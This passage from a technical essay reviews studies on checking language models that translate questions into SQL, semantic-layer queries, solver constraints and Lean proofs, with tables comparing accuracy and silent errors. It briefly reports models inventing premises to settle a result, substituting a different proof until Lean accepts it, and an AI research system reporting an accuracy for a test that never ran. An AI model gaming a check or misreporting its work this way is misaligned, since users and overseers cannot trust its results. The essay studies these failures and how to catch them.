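One reason was that the ontology did not match its own data. For example, it declares that the property `maximum` holds decimal numbers, but all 139 stored values are integers. Two annotators examined 32 false alarms and agreed that 17 arose because the ontology did not declare a term in the query. The other reason was that most wrong answers that escaped the check came from queries in which the language model followed a wrong path through the data or applied a wrong filter, and these queries returned plausible results.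 When Orzechowski and colleagues planted errors, the check caught none of the 245 that changed only a query's meaning, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum.

The two studies may differ because the models made different kinds of errors. GPT-4 wrote each query without seeing any results. The newer language models could run queries and revise them before answering, so they had probably already fixed many of the mistakes that an ontology can expose. The remaining errors were more like the one behind the total of 450, where a well-formed query was missing a condition.

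### Writing down what "sales" means

A more direct remedy is to give the language model the definitions it lacks. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested this in April 2026 on a public retail dataset with 25 tables. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote one SQL query per question, without being able to run it first. The prompt contained either the table definitions alone or the table definitions and a short document, of about 2,200 tokens, written by an analyst. The figures are percentages of correct answers on 99 questions. One of the original 100 was dropped because its reference query was too demanding to run.

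| Language model | Tables only | Tables and document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 |

A document like this is a simple semantic layer, a written explanation of what a database's tables, measures and terms mean. The choice among the three language models made no significant difference in either condition.

The document helped most where the right query wasn't clear from the tables. Two tables recorded sales, one for online orders and one for all channels, and the document defined "sales" by itself as online sales. Another table listed the stock of each product in each store on each day. Without the document, the language models often added up all the days and got stock levels about a thousand times too high. The data ended in December 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that counted back from the current date found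 nothing.

The language models could output only SQL in both conditions, so that restriction cannot explain the gain. With the table definitions alone, about half of the answers were still wrong. For the first premise of the argument, this means that having language models write queries instead of prose removes invented figures, but the models still have to guess what the question means. The document replaced some of that guesswork with rules they could follow.

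The size of the gain is uncertain for several reasons. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for semantic layers. The analyst knew the dataset, although not the final wording of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own. GPT-5.4 also got 4 questions right only without the document, compared with 27 only with it. For Sonnet, the numbers were 8 and 30.

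Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite further evidence from BIRD, a 2023 benchmark in which some prompts included a sentence of background knowledge. The sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%. Since people gained as much as GPT-4 did, the missing information must have been a large part of the difficulty.

### A refusal or a plausible number

When a semantic layer is a document, the language model may not follow it. Other semantic layers are programs that write the SQL themselves. In dbt Labs' semantic layer, the language model picks from defined measures and groupings, such as total losses by policy, and a program called MetricFlow turns the choice into a query. MetricFlow also writes any joins the query needs, so the language model cannot get them wrong.

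In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) of dbt Labs compared this design with ordinary SQL on 11 of Sequeda's insurance questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each answered every question 20 times with each method. Three of the questions needed joins that the semantic layer could not express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

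| Questions | SQL, Sonnet | SQL, Codex | Semantic layer, Sonnet | Semantic layer, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer covered | 62.5 | 51.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 that it did not cover | 70.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All 11 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| All 11, after adding three tables | 90.0 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 100 |

The overall scores of 64.5% and 72.7% are fairly close, but according to Ganz and Perigaud, the semantic layer failed with an error message, while SQL failed with a plausible wrong number. The refusals also meant losing correct answers, because Codex answered all three refused questions correctly every time in SQL. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* adds that the SQL method had no way to flag these joins as difficult, so a right answer depended on the language model happening to write the correct query.

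To close the gap, Ganz and Perigaud had a language model design three extra database tables, explicitly to cover all 11 questions. The last row of the table therefore describes a semantic layer fitted to the test. The test is also small. Muller-Molina (2026) reports in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* that in September 2026 another vendor answered all 220 runs correctly without a hand-built semantic layer.

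The semantic layer can silently return wrong data, although Ganz and Perigaud write that it never does. MetricFlow guarantees a correct query for the measure that the language model picks, but the model can pick the wrong measure. In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 87% of the covered questions right, and Ganz and Perigaud do not say whether the rest ended in errors or wrong numbers.

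TrustSQL, a benchmark from 2024, scores systems with a penalty for wrong answers, like the $L$ used earlier, and lets the user set its size, as Wu describes. If every failure of the semantic layer on the original 11 questions was a refusal, it scores 72.7 whatever the penalty. If every failed SQL query returned a wrong number, SQL scores

$$64.5 - 35.5L$$

which is 29 at $L = 1$ and falls below zero once $L$ exceeds about 1.8. Beyond that point, users would be better off with no system at all. For Allemang and Sequeda's system the limit is about 3.7, so its ontology and check would still not make it worth using where a wrong figure does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

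A system can avoid all unsupported claims by never answering, so *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) proposes reporting the share of requests the system answers as a separate figure.

### Wu's rule

Wu goes further than dbt Labs and gives the language model no part in the query. Under Wu's rule, a component that can fabricate information may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. The system is meant for people who cannot read SQL and will act on whatever figure they get, such as a sales manager who wants to know which store sold the most of a product last week.

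Wu divides the work into four roles.

| Role | Task | Language model allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Records what the user has specified and leaves the rest blank | Yes |
| Elicitor | Chooses what to ask next and words the question | Yes |
| Grounder | Matches the request to a question the system can answer, or reports that it cannot | No |
| Compiler | Turns the matched question into a query, always the same one | No |

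From 2021 to 2024 Wu led the development of such a system at Apple, where sales staff used it for about two years. It had a few thousand question templates, with blanks for details such as the product, the city and the date. For each template, someone who knew the database had recorded which table to read and how to add up the figures.

In one of Wu's examples, a user types only "sales". The system asks for details, and the user adds phones, premium-tier stores and the city of Riverton. The grounder finds a matching template, and the system asks whether the user means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" It runs the query only after the user agrees. If no template matches, the system lists similar questions it can answer.

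Some requests don't fit any template because they have no single right answer. In Wu's database, a store could be both premium-tier and standard. Suppose premium stores sold 300 phones and standard stores sold 400, but 100 of those phones were counted in both figures because they came from a store with both labels. A request for the sales of "premium and standard stores" could mean the two figures, their sum of 700, or the 600 phones actually sold. A language model that writes SQL would probably pick one reading and return a believable number. Wu's system asked the user to choose one type of store at a time.

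The system declines because it has no way to express the request, which Wu calls structural abstention. Statistical abstention first produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it, as the consistency check of Kalai and colleagues does. Structural abstention does not need this estimate, which can be wrong. PRECISE worked on the same principle, and Wu credits it with the idea. The new part is the language model in front of the restricted system, which lets users phrase their requests freely.

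Zhang argues that no mechanism inside a database system can establish that a query matches what the user needs, because the need exists only in informal language. A person has to judge the match, and the confirmation helps only if it is specific. In the shop example, a user would agree to "Do you want our total sales?" whether the query returned 370, 450 or 170. A useful confirmation would read more like "the value of all shipped orders, online and in the store". Wu gives a similar warning about financial reports, where leaving out the accounting basis would give users false assurance.

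Even a good confirmation cannot reveal a faulty template. If the person who wrote the sales template forgot about cancelled orders, every user would get 450. Wu acknowledges this and says that the design moves trust to the point when someone writes the template. A mistake in a template affects more people than a single bad query, but an expert can review a few thousand templates in advance, which is impossible for queries that a language model has yet to write.

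Wu lets a language model word the reply, so the model could still change the number. In one of Zhang's examples, a query finds 343 accounts but returns only the first page of 100 rows, and a language model that counts the rows reports 100. Both numbers come from the database. If 12 of the 100 visible accounts meet a further condition, the total that meet it could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because none or all of the other 243 might.

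*Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, 2026) proposes a looser rule for AI systems that carry out research. The language model may write the code, but only the engine may run it, and a result enters the project's records only if it came from such a run. This rule would exclude a reported accuracy of 94% for a test that never ran, but it would not exclude every meaningless number. In another of the paper's examples, an interruption leaves the training program using a new division of the data into training and test sets while the test program uses the old one. Both programs run, but the accuracy is worthless because the test data includes training data.

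### What the rule costs

A system with fixed templates can answer only the questions that somebody has prepared. Wu considers this limitation acceptable when users cannot check the query, the same kinds of question recur, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads SQL and is exploring an unexpected result meets none of these conditions, and Wu recommends an ordinary language model for that work. The confirmation step also slows down users who already know exactly what they want.

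The benefit is harder to judge, because Wu publishes no figures for accuracy, speed or use. The developers never counted how many requests the system answered immediately, how many needed follow-up questions and how many it declined. Wu also knows of no study that tests the central claim that users notice such a system's failures more often than those of a language model that writes SQL. The dbt Labs comparison somewhat supports the idea that restricted systems fail more visibly, but it did not involve users.

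The system's later history is mixed evidence. Wu's team trained a language model to write the SQL directly but decided not to use it, because nothing distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. By the end of Wu's time there, the company was moving to a third design, in which a language model looks up names and dates with software tools and then writes the query. The database still does the arithmetic, and the record of tool calls shows part of how the language model reached its query. But this design breaks Wu's rule, because the language model again decides what the query adds up, and Wu says that when it fails, it gives fluent wrong answers. Wu would now use a template wherever one fits and a language model for the rest, but hasn't settled on a way to show users which of the two produced their answer.

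## Translation errors that are caught and errors that pass

A database gives no warning when it adds up the wrong orders, and neither does a solver when it works from a misstated condition. The fourth premise of the argument is that many translation errors still become visible. This is true of only some kinds of error, and the scheduling problem is small enough to show which.

### Four faulty versions of one problem

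In the three-talk problem, A comes before B, C is not first, and the right answer to "Is A first?" is yes. The table shows what happens if the language model makes one mistake in the premises. The statement is `A = 1` and the denial is `A ≠ 1`.

| Mistake | What the language model writes | What the solver finds | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `A before B` for `A < B` | Nothing, because it cannot read the line | Error message |
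| Dropped constraint | No line for "C is not first" | CAB fits the denial, ABC fits the statement | "Cannot be determined" |
| Reversed order | `B < A` for `A < B` | BAC fits the denial, nothing fits the statement | "No" |
| Contradiction | Both `A < B` and `B < A` | Nothing fits the premises | "Yes", if the program tests only the denial |

The syntax error leaves the user without an answer but does no other harm. The same is true of the dropped constraint in this case. Removing a premise never makes more conclusions follow, so a yes/no question may go unanswered but can't get the opposite answer. But if the user asks for a schedule, the solver may return CAB, which puts C first, and nothing marks the schedule as wrong.

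The contradiction is easy to miss because a program that tests only the denial of the conclusion gets the right answer by luck. The program would also answer yes to "Is C first?" unless it first checked that the premises have a solution.

The reversed order is the worst of the four errors. `B < A` fits a consistent, well-formed description of some other session, so no test of the formal model alone can reveal the mistake. Finding it requires comparing the model with the English text, which an engine cannot read.

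### How many real errors still run

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* sorts the wrong formal models that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on their first attempt.

| Type of problem | Wrong formal models | Ran without an error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 1,088 | 957 (88%) |
| Constraints | 220 | 86 (39%) |
| Planning | 187 | 187 (100%) |

More than four in five of the wrong formal models ran. Not all of these were silent errors, because the count includes logic problems that wrongly came out as "cannot be determined". Still, the fourth premise looks weak for language models of this quality. They rarely break the rules of a formal language they know well, so most of their remaining errors are errors of meaning. On constraint problems, however, both language models still often wrote programs that failed to run.

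Errors by weaker language models are easier to detect. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attributed 60% to 80% of their errors to invalid formal models. Better language models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those may go undetected.

The planning figure includes 116 failures caused by faulty descriptions in Planetarium, a benchmark that pairs English descriptions of planning problems with formal ones. In its floor-tile problems, where robots paint a grid of tiles, half of the 6,172 descriptions reverse every "above" and "right of" relation. They also put each robot's own name where its tile should be, as in "The robot is at tile robot1." The language models translated these descriptions as written, and the scoring software marked every translation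 wrong. With corrected descriptions, Haiku got 52 of the 58 affected problems in the sample right and Sonnet got 49. Software both generated the descriptions and scored the results, so nobody had to read the text, and the reversed relations went unnoticed in thousands of problems.

### Sending the engine's complaints back

Many systems, including Logic-LM, return the engine's error message to the language model and ask for a corrected version. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that does this, allowing up to three attempts. It solved every problem in one of five sets of logic problems but scored below Logic-LM on two of the others. Since both systems use error messages, we can learn little from that comparison about how much the messages help.

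A better test restricts the repairs to formal models that failed to run. On constraint problems, this raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over the first attempt. On logic and planning problems it made practically no difference, because nearly all the wrong formal models there had run. Of the four faulty versions of the scheduling problem, an error message catches only the first. (The contradiction produces "no solution", which is a result and not an error.)

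Having the language model review its own formal model often does more harm than good. Self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct formal models (11.8%), more than it fixed. On logic problems, it flagged every wrong formal model but also 90.6% of the right ones. It lowered Sonnet's accuracy on the planning problems from 79.7% to 70.3%.

### Diagnosis by ordinary software

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* introduces DRAGO, a repair system in which ordinary software, rather than the language model, looks for faults. The software runs three kinds of test, and the language model rewrites only the part that the software identifies as faulty.

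- Some tests look only at the formal model, for example at whether it uses the permitted names and gives each relation the right number of arguments.
- Others run the engine again. If a set of constraints has no solution, the software removes blocks of constraints in turn to find the ones that conflict. For logic problems it tests the premises for consistency, and for planning problems it tests whether any sequence of actions could reach each part of the goal.
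- A few compare the formal model with the English text by fixed rules. If the text mentions five blocks and the formal model declares four, the software reports it.

DRAGO also checks the rewrite, keeping it only if it still runs and has fewer serious faults than the old version. A rewrite that changes the answer from "cannot be determined" to yes or no generally needs further support, such as a fresh translation that gives the same answer, because a language model asked to fix an undetermined result can do so by inventing a premise.

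Across five benchmarks and four language models, DRAGO raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 points over the first attempt and 8.7 points over self-review. It introduced errors into 1.3% of the formal models that had been correct. Diagnosis contributed more than the rule for accepting rewrites. When self-review used the same rule, DRAGO still did better in 16 of 20 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average.

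In the scheduling problem, tests like these would find the syntax error and the contradiction. They would also flag the dropped constraint, because DRAGO treats an undetermined result in a logic problem as suspicious and reports an arrangement for each answer. But it can't distinguish a missing premise from a question that the text leaves open, as happens in over a third of the logic problems. This probably explains much of its 42.6% false-alarm rate on correct formal models. If a scheduling or planning problem still has a solution without the missing constraint, there may be nothing to flag. The reversed order would pass all three kinds of test.

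### Tying each constraint to its words

Code can catch a reversed order only if each constraint is linked to the phrase it translates. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) do this for language models small enough to run on a laptop by requiring the model to copy out the phrase for each constraint. Ordinary code then checks that the phrase occurs in the problem and that the constraint agrees with it. If the phrase is "A comes before B" and the constraint is `B < A`, the code swaps the two letters.

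They tested this on 120 ordering problems like the one with the three talks, but with three, five or seven objects. In the table, "solver only" means the solver ran what the language model wrote, with only small syntax corrections. The filter rejected every formal model that the text did not fully support, and repaired none. The last column, the share of silent errors, is calculated from the other published figures.

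| Language model | Method | Right | No answer | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Solver only | 27.5% | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Filter | 25.0% | 74.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Repair | 93.3% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3n | Solver only | 10.8% | 6.7% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 3n | Filter | 5.8% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 3n | Repair | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

When answering directly, Qwen got 31.7% of the problems right and Gemma got 35.0%. Repair turned the pipeline from useless to very good for Qwen, but Gemma was barely more accurate with the repaired pipeline than when answering directly, and it still made silent errors on most problems. On a different set of ordering problems, a third model, Phi-4-mini, got 4.2% right with the repaired pipeline and 18.3% when answering directly.

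Two features of the test make these results look better than they are. The filter compared each formal model with the benchmark's own list of correct constraints, which a real system would not have, so its near-zero error rate is what a perfect check would achieve. A hand-written program could also translate all 120 problems without a language model, and a solver using its constraints got every problem right. Much of Qwen's gain may therefore come from rules that could have done the translation alone. Such rules work for phrases like "finished second" or "to the left of", but would be much harder to write for a contract or a law.

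### Asking more than once

Another approach is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. If each of three translations had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, two or more would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the language model misread the text the same way every time, the error rate would stay at 10%.

Real errors are closer to the second case. When Sonnet translated 500 hard logic problems three times each, the three results differed on only 7 problems, although about 23% of the translations gave the wrong answer. For the two Claude models together, choosing among three translations raised accuracy on logic problems from 78.6% to 80.0%. A selector that always picked a correct translation when there was one would have reached only 81.3%, while DRAGO reached 88.8%. Repetition helped more on constraint problems, raising accuracy from 39.2% to 44.1%, probably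 because more of those errors were slips that a second attempt could avoid.

A solver can compare two translations exactly by searching for an arrangement that satisfies one and not the other. If it finds none, the two formal models are equivalent, as with `A < B` and `B > A`, which differ only as text. For `A < B` and `B < A`, it finds the order ABC, which satisfies only the first. This test is stricter than a vote on the final answers, because two different formal models can give the same answer to one question and different answers to the next. It requires both translations to use the same names for the same things.

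Amazon Web Services sells a service based on this idea, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first translates a company's written policy into logic, which the company can review, and the service then tests a chatbot's replies against it. The service translates each reply more than once, and if the translations disagree too much, it reports the reply as ambiguous and gives no verdict. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of replies that get no verdict. A service that decided 30 replies out of 100 and got all 30 right would have perfect accuracy on its verdicts but be no help with the other 70. Agreement between translations of a reply also doesn't protect against a mistake in the translated policy, because every verdict relies on that policy.

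### Translating back

Another way to check a formal model is to translate it back into English. In the most elaborate version of this check, described in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model translated a rule from Texas traffic or wildlife law into logic, turned the logic back into English without seeing the original rule, and translated that English into logic again. The solver Z3 then tested whether the two formal models were equivalent. If they were not, a language model judged which of the three steps had gone wrong, and the system redid that step and those after it, up to three times.

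| Rules | Language model | Equivalent at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| 150 traffic rules | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| 77 wildlife rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| 76 wildlife rules | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

These figures measure agreement between two formal models, not faithfulness to the original rules. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formal models with the rules, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors, so most of the failures were false alarms. The models that passed had errors less often, as expected, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

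Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses an omission if both formal models contain it. It can miss other errors too, because it doesn't use the original rule. Suppose the first translation of the scheduling problem is wrongly written as `B < A`. An accurate back-translation gives "B comes before A", an accurate second translation gives `B < A` again, and the test passes. The dropped constraint passes in the same way. The test directly measures only whether the two later steps preserved the meaning of the first formal model. The result can still be indirect evidence about the first step, since a convoluted rule is likely to cause trouble at every step.

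The repairs also achieved less than the rise in agreement suggests. With Claude on the traffic rules, about three quarters of the repairs were to one of the two later steps and left the original formal model, the one that a pipeline would use, unchanged.

Comparing the back-translation with the original text avoids this weakness. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models for this. The first sees only the formal statement and describes it in English. It isn't shown the original request because a reader who expects a specification to describe sorting tends to find sorting in it. The second compares the description with the request. In one of the paper's examples, a specification requires a program's output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. An empty list is in increasing order, so a program that always returns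 an empty list meets the specification, and a proof of this is valid.

Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs, each with a request and a formal statement in one of four languages. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets a written contract. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. Dafny's verifier accepts all 182 of the defective Dafny examples.

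The table shows the average of two rates: the share of faithful statements that a method accepted and the share of defective ones it rejected. The single call and the two-step method received the same advice on which differences to ignore and which to look for.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call that sees both texts | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Blind description, then comparison | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

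Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For Lean, the share of faithful statements accepted rose from about 71% to 87%, but the share of defective ones caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid silent errors would be better off with the single call. The gain also shrank as the language model making the comparison got stronger. In tests where that model saw both the formal statement and its description, the strongest model did about as well with a single call.

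Amster and colleagues also measured how sensitive these judgments are to wording by rewriting formal statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. Depending on the language, the single call accepted 70% to 92% of the original faithful statements but only 64% to 82% of the rewritten ones. With the blind description, the ranges were 78% to 95% and 77% to 90%, so rewording still had some effect. The defective statements were cruder than many real mistakes. For Isabelle, 285 of the 310 were just the negation of the right statement. A check that does well on these could do much worse at catching a missing condition.

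All these methods assume that a language model describes a formal model accurately. *Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, 2026) provides some support for this, using a notation that linguists developed for the meaning of English sentences. Claude Opus 5 turned the notation into English that kept nearly all of the meaning. In the other direction, it wrote exactly the right notation for only 1.4% of sentences, while a conventional parser managed 50.5%. Many of the misses were small, such as choosing the wrong one of two labels for "find", and the parser had an advantage because its own grammar had supplied the reference answers. Still, the gap is useful for checking, because the check relies on turning formal notation into English, which the language model does well. The gap also means that a fluent description of a formal model is no evidence that the same language model could have written the formal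 model correctly.

A person, rather than a second language model, can make the final comparison. Anyone who asked about the three talks would notice if the description put B before A. As with database queries, this works only if the description is specific and the user reads it. It is impractical for something like the Texas laws, whose formal vocabulary has close to 200 terms.

### Mathematical proofs and the prose around them

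Engines offer their strongest guarantees in mathematics, so the limits of those guarantees are clearest there. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. But Lean does not check whether the formal theorem means the same as the English one, or whether the formal proof follows the argument in the accompanying paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a valid Lean proof that does not match the argument it was meant to translate. The theorem is that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the incorrect factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for the same argument in Lean. The language model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem, which is true, but not the original argument. The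 usual procedure encourages such substitutions because the language model revises its text until Lean accepts a proof, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original.

Their main case is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" in finite time. The Lean theorem is proved, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that. They also make no claim that the argument in OpenAI's paper is wrong. The dispute is over whether the Lean proof verifies the paper's argument, and they found two places where it does not. In one, the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another:

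$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest Lean result needs $m+5$ derivatives, so it is weaker. In the other step, the Lean proof bounds the effect of pressure by a different method and gets a different inequality. Mathematicians therefore have to check these steps of the paper in the ordinary way. The discrepancies do not affect the final theorem, which the Lean code proves by a different argument.

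Translating a whole text is harder than finding a formal proof of one given theorem, because every definition and intermediate result must also keep its meaning. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had a formal version. Jack McCarthy, who examined that book, could not find a single statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another reviewer, Brian Nugent, looked at the book on algebraic geometry and found that the results proved there were already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Both reviewers assessed individual books rather than auditing the collection. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems, and those checks missed the errors.

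A more careful design might catch many of these errors. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses a judge that sees a blind back-translation of the Lean theorem. Before giving a score, the judge must decide whether the back-translation implies the textbook statement and whether the textbook statement implies the back-translation. If only the first implication holds, the Lean theorem is stronger than the original, which is acceptable. If the first fails, the Lean theorem normally gets the lowest score, because it doesn't establish what the textbook claims.

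### A limit in principle

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no checking procedure can be complete. Their example is a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ with whole-number coefficients. For some number $e$, the author takes the equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$$

and picks out the values of $n$ (from 0, 1, 2 and so on) that make it impossible to solve with natural numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$. The author calls the smallest of these values $n_e$, sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. For $p_e = x_1 + x_2 - n$ it does not, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is a solution for every $n$.

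Lean can accept a translation of the remark anyway. Its usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so $n_e$, which the original fails to define, becomes 0 in the translation. Then $r_e$ becomes 1 and the equation holds.

To avoid this, a translator would have to determine whether $n_e$ exists. No program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in natural numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Deciding whether $n_e$ exists is harder still, because it depends on infinitely many such equations. When $k$ is at least 9, even a machine that could tell whether any program will stop could not settle it in every case. Bastounis and colleagues extend the result to problems arbitrarily high on the standard scale of undecidability, and they summarise it informally by saying that faithful translation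 is harder than any computational problem.

According to *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), a program can always list the possible readings of a sentence, but no program can always choose the faithful one. A system could still ask the sentence's author or decline to translate, just as a solver for the halting problem could reply "unknown".

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it gives no estimate of how often real texts contain such a definition. It is also debatable whether the example is about ambiguity, since the author's sentence has one clear meaning and the undecidable part is whether the definition succeeds. A translator could write "if $n_e$ exists, then" in front of the equation, which would make the hidden assumption visible without settling it. Ordinary mistranslations, which don't depend on undecidability, are a more pressing problem. If a language model writes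 "prime" for "odd" in "there are infinitely many odd numbers", Lean will accept a proof of the mistranslated statement.

The best practical reply is that a person can read a formal statement without reading its proof. Amrollahi and colleagues make this point about mathematical benchmarks, which usually deal with one theorem at a time. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. A mathematician who checks that line and the definitions it uses can rely on Lean to check the proof. The Navier–Stokes theorem needs more definitions, but its statement is also far shorter than its proof.

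This helps more when most of the formal model is proof, which the user can skip, and less when most of it is statement. In the scheduling problem, the user has to read five lines and the solver does the rest. A translated law or company policy has no proof to skip, since every line is a premise that somebody has to compare with the text. The reader also needs to know the conventions of the formal language. The faulty translation of the textbook remark is only a few lines long, but it looks right to anyone who doesn't know that Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set as 0.

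## Facts and assumptions the input does not supply

A formal model can match its text line by line and still not give the engine enough to reach an answer. Suppose a contract says that the recipient of confidential information may use it only for the purpose for which the owner disclosed it. Does it follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the contract? With $u$ standing for a purpose, the translation might be:

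```
text:       ∀u (UsedFor(u) → DisclosedFor(u))
statement:  ∀u (UsedFor(u) → StatedInContract(u))
```

The solver finds a situation that fits the text but not the statement, in which the owner explained the purpose over the phone and nobody wrote it into the contract. It also finds situations that fit both, so the result is "cannot be determined". Adding the line `∀u (DisclosedFor(u) → StatedInContract(u))` would change the result to yes, and many readers would make that assumption without noticing. If the language model leaves the line out, the user can see that the question wasn't settled, but if it adds the line, the user gets a definite answer that depends on an invented premise.

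### Contracts under a strict reading

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, took this example from ContractNLI, a benchmark that pairs text from 607 real non-disclosure agreements with statements the text may entail, contradict or leave open ("neutral"). The original labels follow an ordinary legal reading. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by the solver's standard, which allows no unstated assumptions. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them from "entailed" or "contradicted" to "neutral". The strict standard is hard to apply even with written guidelines. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

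The researchers then added variants that avoided the missing assumption, for a total of 610 examples. One contract, for instance, covers information in whatever form a party discloses or records it. The claim that this includes "verbally conveyed" information is neutral, but the variant about "recorded" information is entailed.

Five language models classified the examples using several methods, three of which are shown here. In direct answering, the models followed the annotators' guidelines. In the other two methods, they first translated the text and the statement into first-order logic, and then either the model gave a verdict from its own formulas or the solver Z3 computed one. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

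| Language model | Direct answering | Own verdict on formulas | Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

With Z3, two of the language models scored below the 48% that always answering "neutral" would have scored, and Qwen barely matched it. Only Claude was more accurate with the solver than when answering directly. The next table shows the types of error that explain these results. An unsupported verdict is "entailed" where the strict label is "neutral", and a missed entailment is the reverse. The last column gives the share of examples for which the language model still had no usable code after three rounds of repair.

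| Language model | Unsupported, direct | Unsupported, Z3 | Missed, direct | Missed, Z3 | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 28.7% |

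Z3 cut unsupported verdicts by more than half for all five language models, but it also increased missed entailments for each of them. The missed entailments are translation errors, not gaps in the contracts, because the strict label means that the text was sufficient to establish the entailment. For example, the formulas might use two names for the same party without connecting them.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. A wrong "neutral" sends a lawyer back to the contract, while an unsupported "entailed" may lead a client to rely on a protection the contract does not give. Suppose, as in the earlier scoring rule, that a wrong "neutral" or an unusable program scores zero and every other wrong verdict scores $-L$. Z3 then scores higher than direct answering once $L$ exceeds about 0.3 for GPT-OSS and about 1.5 for DeepSeek, with Qwen and Llama in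 between.

The test favours the solver because the labels use the solver's definition of entailment. Claude's listed error types with Z3 account for only 12% of the examples, but its accuracy of 74.5% means it got 25.5% wrong, so the 3.9% figure may be too low.

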